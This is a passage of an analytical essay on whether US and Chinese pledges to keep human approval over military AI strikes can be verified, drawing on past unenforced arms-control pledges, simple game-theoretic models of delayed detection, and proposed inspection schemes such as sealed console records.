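Governments could also feel pressure from their own citizens and officers, whose support for human control may depend on what the enemy does. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, tested this on the American public in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had asked about autonomous weapons in isolation and found wide opposition. In his survey experiments, Horowitz gave respondents different scenarios. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

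That result fits an assurance game better than a fixed moral objection, since many respondents seemed willing to hold back only while others did. But it is ten years old, and it concerns developing a weapon rather than removing an officer's approval. Fear of a rival's weapons may also affect opinion more than trust in a rival's promise, so people who favour automation when they hear that China is automating may not favour human approval when they hear that China has promised it.

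A direct test would tell one group of respondents that China had promised to require human approval, give a second group the same promise with proof that China had broken it, and tell a third group nothing about China. If half of the uninformed group supports human approval, reliably detecting a rise to 60 per cent would take about 390 people in each group, and detecting a rise to 55 per cent would take nearly 1,600. Polling firms can find that many members of the public. Officers, who would actually apply the rule, are much harder to recruit. With 100 in each group, a researcher could reliably detect only a shift of about 20 percentage points and could easily miss a modest effect.

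## Earlier pledges between rivals without enforcement

The record of American and Chinese conduct since Lima covers only two years and fits several explanations. Washington, Moscow and Beijing have been making other unenforced promises for much longer. In 1991–92 the United States and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Washington agreed with Moscow in 1994 and with Beijing in 1998 that they would not aim nuclear missiles at each other. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and in 2022 the United States pledged to stop destroying satellites in missile tests.

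### What good compliance can hide

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states generally keep their international agreements, even though other states rarely punish breaches. They blamed most violations on vague wording, lack of capacity or economic shocks, and recommended consultation, technical help and transparency rather than sanctions.

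Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments usually keep their agreements, but not that this shows enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less after the cuts, and in a district that made none. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with little time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. A good record of compliance may therefore mean only that they promised what they would have done anyway.

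To allow for this selection problem, Downs and colleagues look at the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done. Several famous arms agreements were shallow by this measure. The 1972 SALT interim agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction.

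The deeper an agreement is, the greater the temptation to cheat. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If both cut by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The same pattern holds in the harbour game. Suppose that each round has a weight of 0.95 relative to the one before, and that each round of retaliation costs the cheat 2 points. The threat of one round is enough to deter a state that would gain 1 point by automating first. If it would gain 5 points, its rival must threaten three rounds, and if it would gain 20, fifteen rounds. If it would gain more than 38 points, no length of retaliation is enough to deter it.

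Any estimate of a promise's depth is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what the state would have done without it. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that almost all studies of how treaties influence states have this problem. The best available evidence is the government's plans before the promise and its stated reasons for making it.

### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells. In normal circumstances, it would also keep tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps.

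Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to put naval weapons into central storage. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and also promised to cut sea-based tactical weapons by a third and air-defence warheads and air-launched weapons by half. These speeches and Bush's became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

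NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying warheads in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017).

Neither side could inspect the other, and they never agreed on definitions or starting figures. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so even a truthful report of warheads destroyed would not have established how many remained. If Russia had announced that it had destroyed 9,000, an American analyst would have expected 3,000 to remain under the low estimate and nearly 12,700 under the high one.

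Russia gave few reports on its cuts. In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, claimed cuts of 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in missile defence and 30 per cent on the navy's nuclear submarines, close to what Yeltsin had promised. He said the promise about the ground forces was to remove their weapons completely, but Gorbachev had promised to eliminate the warheads, and warheads removed from the ground forces could still be kept in storage.

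American officials changed their assessment of Russia's compliance several times. In 2005 a Russian general told them he could not say that Russia would carry out all its pledges, and the State Department complained that Moscow had not disclosed the fate of several kinds of warhead. The department's 2017 compliance report raised no such concern. In 2020 the department concluded that Russia was not keeping all its commitments, because it retained nuclear-capable missiles for its ground forces. A later report found Russia in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The table of contents of the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) lists no chapter on the initiatives. Russia's conduct may have changed, but the shifts could equally reflect different readings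 of the same thin evidence.

Both governments had reasons of their own for making the initiatives, which look like the deepest promise of the four. Bush was worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union came apart. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Moscow had the same fear, especially about weapons in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Downs and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the nuclear and conventional treaties of the period. The cuts in those treaties look deep when measured against Soviet plans, but the state that made those plans had ceased to exist.

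Gorbachev's reply is still better evidence of reciprocity than anything in the record on military AI. It came within days and closely matched Bush's categories. Fear of losing warheads in the Caucasus explains why he would withdraw artillery shells from there, but it explains less well why he would take nuclear weapons off ships, which looks more like a response to Bush.

Russian support for the pledge weakened when Russia's interests changed. In 1996, as NATO prepared to expand, the defence minister Igor Rodionov wrote that Russia might have to put more tactical nuclear weapons at its borders. According to Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, Russia now keeps far more of these weapons than the United States does, to make up for what it sees as its conventional inferiority. The doubts about Russia's compliance mainly concern its ground forces, where that inferiority would matter most.

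### Missiles without targets, 1994 and 1998

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer have targets in each other's countries. They said in a joint statement, reprinted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* (1998), that the two countries would stop operating nuclear forces "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Clinton's similar agreement with Jiang Zemin, reached in Beijing in June 1998, is the closest precedent for the Lima statement.

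The United States made the change in software. Trident and Peacekeeper missiles held no targeting information. The older Minuteman III was set to hit the open ocean because its computers always need a reference point. Crews could restore the targets in seconds to minutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

That speed made the promise almost impossible to check. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* pointed out in 1994 that outside observers were not allowed to confirm the new settings. Access would hardly have helped, because a crew could have given a missile a new target within five minutes of an inspection. American politicians remained uneasy, and in June 1997 the House of Representatives took up a proposal that the president certify what had happened to Russian missiles.

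The pledge did little to reduce the missiles' readiness. A START-era study, available from Brookings (2016), estimated that the United States could launch about 2,700 strategic warheads within minutes and Russia about 2,100. Both could fire while incoming missiles were still in flight, and retargeting would have taken little of that time.

The agreements offered some protection against accidents. A Minuteman III launched by a technical fault would fall into the sea. The agreements would not make a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning any safer, since the order would include targets. Jiang and Clinton also wanted to send a political signal. Jiang said the 1998 agreement showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*.

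China had insisted that any deal include a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and talks before Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997 failed over this demand. American officials rejected such promises as meaningless and unverifiable, but critics had the same complaint about non-targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. A promise not to strike first would also have conflicted with American doctrine, which kept open the option of using nuclear weapons to stop a large conventional attack. Washington refused that promise and accepted one to aim missiles at the ocean, which did not conflict with its doctrine, much as the selection problem would predict.

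No public evidence suggests that anyone broke either agreement, but nobody outside the missile forces could have known if they had.

### Commercial hacking, 2015

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as hacking a defence ministry.

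Obama and Xi reached their 2015 agreement on commercial hacking under the threat of American sanctions. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing him to freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious hacking. By September, according to press reports, his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told business leaders that his government was preparing measures and that relations would face "significant strains" if the two countries did not settle the matter.

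The American security company FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) provides the main evidence of what followed. Its analysts examined 72 groups of hackers suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and identified 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. They found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

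But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye concluded that the promise was one event among several changes already under way:

- Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central command.
- His campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment for private business.
- Earlier reports had exposed Chinese units, including one by the company's own Mandiant subsidiary in 2013.
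- The indictments and the threat of sanctions had raised the price of being caught.

The number fell further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment during it. This second fall is the best evidence that the summit itself had an effect, but a government that meant to behave well for only a few weeks would have done the same.

Hackers may also have become harder to detect. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* recounts that some had given themselves away by using the army's servers to look at their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts. Greg Austin, a researcher quoted there, thought China had moved from collecting everything to more precise theft. Suppose hackers made 100 break-ins a month in 2014, of which defenders noticed 70, and 50 a month two years later, of which defenders noticed five. The published figure would have fallen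 by 93 per cent, although the real number had only halved.

Outsiders also found it hard to tell what a break-in was for. One group copied files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016, apparently to take them. The files could have helped either a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese navy, and only theft to help the manufacturer would have broken the promise. Three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor firms in April and May 2016, but the analysts did not see them take any data.

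The later evidence has the same weakness. Google Cloud profiles a group that has worked for China's naval modernisation since at least 2013 and targeted engineering, transport and defence firms, which is compatible with military espionage. But in December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and their customers, and the Justice Department said the hacking violated China's commitment. China denied the accusation. By then the Trump administration had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods. Beijing may have concluded that it would suffer economic penalties whether or not its hackers held back, in which case the threat of penalties would no longer have restrained it.

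The 2015 promise was probably deeper than the non-targeting pledges, because stolen designs were valuable to Chinese industry. But theft had begun to decline before the promise, which weakens the case that the promise changed much. Downs and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. In both cases governments may have promised to continue what was already happening. However, the threat of sanctions that led to the 2015 promise may also have caused some of the early decline in theft.

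### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth to hit satellites. It was the first country to make this promise, and no international law forbids such tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

Anyone with a good radar can detect a breach of a pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests, because a destroyed satellite leaves a cloud of fragments, which several governments and companies track. Countries had carried out 16 such tests since 1968, producing more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Russia's test in November 2021 created over 1,500 pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, according to Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing*.

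Canada joined the pledge in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. Japan and Germany followed in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. By the time the Stimson Center published *Shifting Out of Neutral*, 34 countries besides the United States had joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile.

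No government that made the promise is known to have broken it. No government appears to have carried out such a test since Russia did in 2021. New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026) reports that governments mostly attack satellites by other means, such as jamming or hacking.

Four and a half years without a test is weak evidence that the pledge worked. Countries held sixteen tests in the 54 years before it, or about three a decade. If tests had continued at random at that rate, a gap this long would still have occurred about one time in four. Countries that never made the pledge also held no tests during this period, so even if the gap was not due to chance, the pledge cannot fully explain it.

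The promise required little change from the countries that made it. The Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that tracks space security, said it confirmed what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). None of the first countries to follow the United States had ever carried out an anti-satellite test. The United States also gained diplomatically, because it had long opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space without offering an alternative.

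The promise left the United States free to keep missiles that can reach satellites, test them without hitting anything, and use them in a war. Such weapons may also be losing value. When an armed force relies on a network of hundreds of small satellites, an enemy gains little by destroying one, as the Secure World Foundation points out, while the debris endangers everyone's spacecraft. Downs and colleagues think such changes in technology or prices are one way cooperation can deepen without punishment, because they give states less reason to cheat.

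### Hotlines and rules at sea

Confidence-building measures have a longer record because they require less of rivals. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 in response to the Cuban missile crisis and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline led to a pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016 Obama used the system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. The message was delivered, but its effect on Russian conduct is hard to establish.

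A hotline has lasted partly because it imposes almost no obligations that either side could violate. The 2026 incident channel could likewise stay open for decades, but that would not be evidence that either army had kept its officers in charge.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement came closer to restraining conduct. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another, and the two navies agreed to keep a safe distance and not to simulate attacks. A captain could see whether the other ship was pointing its guns at him, and the navies met regularly to discuss complaints. The agreement served both sides because neither navy wanted a collision to start a war. It shows that rivals can keep to a rule about how individual officers behave if the other side's officers are there to watch.

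Russia stopped reporting under the Vienna Document in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Exchanging information had not prevented the war, and by then Russia had little to lose by stopping. Other governments also lost little warning, since the larger breach of trust had already happened. When Russia violated a related treaty on conventional forces, NATO governments withheld notifications, data and inspections from Russia but continued to provide them to the treaty's other members. This was a sensible way to retaliate, but it can hardly have hurt a country willing to fight a war in Europe.

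### What the lasting pledges had in common

| Pledge | Reason to hold back without a promise | Could a rival see a breach? | Penalty in prospect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Strong in 1991, weaker for Russia within five years | Hardly | None | Large cuts; doubts about Russian ground forces |
| Non-targeting | Strong, since it cost almost nothing | No | None | No known breach |
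| Commercial hacking | Mixed | Partly | American sanctions | Sharp fall, then renewed theft by American accounts |
| Anti-satellite tests | Strong for those who joined | Yes | Criticism | No known breach by those who joined |

The pledges lasted best where the states had their own reasons to hold back. When Russia's reasons weakened, so did its commitment to removing nuclear weapons from its ground forces. This pattern resembles the assurance game. Four well-known cases cannot prove the point, and the list is also subject to the selection problem because it omits promises that governments considered but refused to make.

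Nobody could check the pledge on targeting, yet its record is as clean as that of the pledge on satellites, which anybody could check. Visibility therefore did not make states keep their promises, but it may have affected who signed. China and Russia both accepted targeting pledges, China's in 1998, and both voted against the 2022 satellite commitment. Both governments had other objections to the American approach in space, but a state that wants to keep an option open has more to lose from a promise if everyone would see it broken.

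Clear wording helped outsiders judge whether states had kept their pledges. They could tell whether a satellite had been destroyed, but the terms "eliminate" and "commercial advantage" left room for years of argument.

Only the hacking promise carried a credible penalty, and it was also the promise in which a state most clearly gave up something it wanted. This fits the argument about depth, as does a later comparison of multilateral environmental agreements, which found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement. That correlation may exist simply because governments willing to make deep cuts are also more willing to accept penalties.

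Downs and colleagues describe how changing a rule can make a penalty usable. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success, because inspectors rarely caught a ship in the act. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could see in port, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

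Detecting violations is not enough to make a state keep its pledge. Japan broke the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, partly in secret. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. In 2013 the United States confronted Russia over a cruise missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Russia denied the charge for six years while it kept building the missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

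A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches most resembles the non-targeting pledge, because governments have their own reasons to keep it and a rival cannot check whether they do. A pledge that an officer will approve each conventional strike is closer to the one against commercial hacking, because a state gives up a real advantage by keeping it and can hide a breach. If that comparison holds, a government would need to fear some penalty to keep its word, and neither Washington nor Beijing has threatened one in connection with its 2026 promises. Obama could threaten sanctions in 2015 because American companies had found the intruders in their own networks. A country hit by a drone has the wreckage, but that may not show whether anyone approved the attack.

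## Checking whether a human made the decision

A drone whose pilot chooses the target can look the same as one that chooses for itself. Some remotely operated weapons can already find, track and rank targets, and need only a human signal to attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting such a weapon to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". That change would be much easier to hide than the cascades of centrifuges a country needs to enrich uranium for bombs.

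A case from Libya shows how little outsiders may be able to establish. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. The drone's capabilities are therefore consistent with both accounts.

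Even proof that an officer approved a strike would not show that she had evaluated the target. Suppose two officers each approve 40 strikes in ten minutes, or one every 15 seconds. One compares every image with a map and finds nothing wrong, while the other presses the key whenever it lights up, yet their logs are identical. An analyst might look for refusals, but a careful officer who rejects one target in 20 on average would still approve 40 in a row about one time in eight. A government could also order a few refusals to make its rubber-stamping look careful.

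The meaning of "approve" is unsettled. Without a shared definition of human control, governments have no shared definition of a breach. Gubrud and Altmann found the same ambiguity in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which required a human operator to "select" the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. They asked whether the operator had to move a cursor over each target or could just say "Go" to a whole group.

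### What a late discovery does to restraint

In the repeated harbour game, a state kept human approval if the weight *w* it gave each round, relative to the one before, was at least one third. That result assumed the rival sees a breach at once. Suppose instead that the rival sees it only after *n* rounds, and then automates permanently.

During those *n* rounds the violator scores 4 instead of 3, gaining 1 point each round. Because later rounds count for less, the gains add up to 1 + *w* + ... + *w*ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − *w*ⁿ)/(1 − *w*). After the discovery it scores 1 instead of 3, losing 2 points each round, and the losses add up to 2*w*ⁿ/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the losses match or exceed the gains, so 2*w*ⁿ ≥ 1 − *w*ⁿ, or *w*ⁿ ≥ 1/3.

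| Rounds before the rival responds | Smallest weight that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| Never | No weight is enough |

If nobody ever detects the breach, the violator gets 4 points every round, and even a very patient government does better by violating the pledge. If a round lasts a year, a government with a weight of 0.85 would hold back only if it expected its rival to respond within six years. A government that thinks war is likely, or expects to lose power soon, has a lower weight and would hold back only if it expected a faster response.

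The relevant delay lasts until the rival acts on a breach, which may be long after it has seen it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators and keeps to an agreement long after they have stopped. If American analysts spotted a breach after two years and their government hesitated for four more, the required weight would rise from 0.58 to 0.83. Better sensors would not prevent such hesitation, which seems realistic given that Washington argued with Moscow for six years over a banned cruise missile.

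A small chance of early discovery can deter cheating more than the certainty of late discovery. Suppose the rival notices the breach with probability *q* in any round. Cheating for one round gains 1 point and risks, with probability *q*, a loss of 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint then requires a weight *w* of at least 1/(1 + 2*q*). If *q* is 10 per cent, the rival takes ten rounds on average to notice, but the required weight is 0.83, compared with 0.90 when discovery always takes ten rounds. Occasional surprise checks may therefore deter more than their average detection time suggests.

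### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and thought governments would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed checking particular attacks afterwards:

1. The operator's console records the images and data that she saw, the commands she gave and a video of her hands on the controls. The record also identifies her and the responsible commander, perhaps through physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
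2. The state keeps the record. A device at the console, called a "glass box" because its design is public, computes a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single bit. The device stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. The console sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the codes and make sure that the boxes work.
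5. After a suspicious attack, the organisation asks the state for the original record and checks it against the stored code.

If the weapon fired at 14:03:05 and the console issued the command at 14:03:09, the command cannot have caused the shot. The scheme would also detect a record that a government invented after being accused. A rival would learn almost nothing from the codes in ordinary times, and during an inquiry the accused state could limit what it reveals to the relevant details.

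The hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but the record could have been false from the start. A state might feed the recorder staged video, or leave an officer's key in the console and let software give the commands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. A state could also keep unregistered drones without glass boxes.

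The recent growth in drone numbers makes the scheme harder to apply. Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Many fly only once, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, so inspectors have only the one at the console. Jamming could also make a lawful attack look like a breach, if it blocked the code that followed the order to fire but not the order itself.

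The sealed record is still the best available evidence of whether the officer really decided, because it could show what was on her screen and how long she looked at it. Its value would depend heavily on how many seconds the state had to save, which Gubrud and Altmann leave open. They would also require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire. This very strict standard would rule out much of the targeting software that armies are now buying. They would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells that people have no time to stop, provided that a human supervises the defences and they protect an inhabited place or vehicle.

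In the post *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) suggested that inspectors might also open a quota of records at random. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 registered attacks in a year, and in 50 of them the video shows an empty chair at the console. Inspectors who opened 20 records would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. By the formula above, a state with a weight of only 0.44 would then hold back. Gubrud thought such checks, together with inspections and ordinary intelligence, should make cheating not worth the risk. He was probably too confident, because a random sample of registered attacks cannot include an unregistered one.

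Gubrud admitted that the 2013 paper had not been widely recognized. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) argued for secure records again. By then, around 40 countries already had armed uncrewed aircraft.

### Other things an inspector could look at

| Check | What it could catch | What a rival would learn | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage and patterns of attack | Drones that cannot receive orders; swarms too large or quick for human control | Design of the captured weapons | Self-destruct devices, encryption, dummy receivers |
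| Control stations, staffing and training | Too few operators for the attacks that a state says people approved | Position of command posts, size and routine of crews | Extra staff on inspection days; operators who approve everything |
| Declared doctrine | Open permission to attack without approval; a sudden change of wording | Official policy | Secret orders |
| Observed exercises | Units that never practise waiting for approval | Tactics, speed, use of radio | Practice elsewhere or in simulators |
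| Limits on deployment areas | Weapons in the wrong place | Little that satellites do not already show | Small drones hidden in trucks or containers |

Examining wreckage is the only method that needs no help from the accused state. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a captured drone cannot receive remote input, and strong evidence against autonomy if it lacks a specialised AI chip. A drone with both a receiver and an AI chip could be autonomous or remotely controlled, and armies have strong reasons to build drones with both. When hundreds of drones react together to events, it suggests that nobody is steering each one, but drones following preprogrammed routes can look similar from a distance. Kallenborn expects forensic work to deter particularly flagrant use of autonomous weapons, but does not claim that it would stop all use.

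Staffing is a more direct test of human control because an inspector can check it with arithmetic, without reading any software. If a state says that officers approved 200 drone strikes in ten minutes and spent 15 seconds on each, the approvals took 50 minutes of work, so at least five officers must have been at consoles. If the unit has only one console, the claim is false. However, the inspector could not tell from this calculation whether the five officers were trained to judge targets or were clerks told to keep pressing a key.

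Doctrine is the easiest thing to disclose and the least informative. Ukraine's 2024 doctrine, quoted in Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), defines unmanned systems as able to perform tasks autonomously, remotely or on a pre-set plan. A Russian reader learns that Ukraine recognises all three ways of operating, but not which one a drone crew used in a particular attack.

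Exercises and tests may reveal more. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms designed to attack major weapon systems, to need extensive trials that a state would struggle to conceal. Simple weapons need much less testing. Kallenborn points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home. Watching test ranges would therefore be a better way to detect a swarm that hunts ships than a small drone that hunts soldiers.

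A limit on deployment areas could make a rival's lack of human control less dangerous, though it would not verify that control. The harbour's officer needs 180 seconds to consider twelve drones, so at 50 metres a second they must be seen nine kilometres out instead of six. If the two states agreed to keep armed drones out of a nine-kilometre zone, and the crew could watch its edge, the officer would have time to consider every drone, whatever software the attacker used. An attacker set on war would ignore the zone, but the crew would know at once that the agreement was over.

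Gubrud and Altmann thought a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, because an inspector can see that a vehicle has no room for people. But governments would also have to give up every remotely piloted drone, and the armies that most need reassurance are buying them fastest.

### Checks designed for data centres

Research on verifying international AI agreements has concentrated on how states train and run large models. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install monitoring hardware in the data centres and build a separate centre, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive data without exposing it to either.

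Similar tools are at earlier stages. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which summarises a brief for the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says that mechanisms built into chips could confirm how much energy, bandwidth or computing power a training run used, but that these are not yet widely available. Scher (2025) argues in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them.

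These tools cannot check a promise about human approval. A large training run needs a building full of chips, while a drone's targeting program can run on a single chip inside the drone. Even a perfect meter in the data centre would show at most that an army had trained a model to recognise tanks, not whether the drone waits for an officer's approval before using that model. Harack warns that detailed rules on mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons face "severe political challenges". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a scheme that works for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets.

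Some of the work could also apply to decision-support systems, which often run on servers. A data centre that both sides trusted might in principle confirm that an army's targeting software includes an approval step. But the army would first have to let a rival's equipment examine a classified program, and probably no general staff would agree to that.

Methods that rely on people look more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification, some of which depend on personnel, such as whistleblower programmes. Operators are best placed to know whether anyone at the console really decides. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. But reporting a breach would be far riskier in a one-party state, so this method too would expose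 violations mainly on one side.

### Checks that reveal too much

A state that keeps its promise might still refuse to let a rival confirm it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why states seldom open their territory to inspectors, even though doing so would usually prove they are not arming. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it, and a deal must meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, the watcher must be likely enough to catch a breach that cheating is unprofitable. Under the security requirement, inspections must not teach the watcher so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if preventing cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

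From this they derive that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see a breach as soon as it happened and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would therefore risk nothing by signing, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. On this view, mistrust alone would not prevent agreement, and the main obstacle is that inspectors would also see other secrets.

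The harbour game shows how the two conditions can conflict. A state with a weight of 0.6 holds back only if its rival has at least a one-in-three chance of catching a breach in each round. Suppose the state can safely accept inspections with at most a one-in-four chance, because more thorough ones would let the rival map its command posts. No deal is then possible, but with a weight of 0.8, a one-in-eight chance would be enough and the two could agree. Patience therefore makes cheating less attractive and allows gentler inspections.

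Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical settings. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The powers limited only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

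The naval example is weaker than it looks, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington treaty. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much spending was at stake, but not how much of it an acceptable form of inspection would have prevented.

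Human approval has nearly every feature associated with a severe trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Removing it is a small, quick change that is hard to tell from permitted activity, and the evidence is in command posts beside a state's most valuable secrets. The trade-off should be worse for China than for the United States, because inspections reveal more in a country that publishes less. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that inspections expose more when armed forces use a technology widely. Armies want AI in logistics, intelligence and targeting, so an inspector looking for the approval step might see all three.

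Sealed records are attractive because they weaken this trade-off, raising the chance of detection while giving the rival only meaningless codes, although inspectors must still visit the consoles. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitoring never leads to a false accusation, but a drone that loses its link because of jamming could cause one.

Rivals that distrust each other can still reach some agreements. In a book published in 2026, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make them more willing to cooperate. States that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to accept lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deceit may take the risk of intensive verification. Washington and Beijing are closer to the first group, so if she is right, their next step is more likely to be a lightly monitored agreement.

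### Waiting too long, or changing slowly

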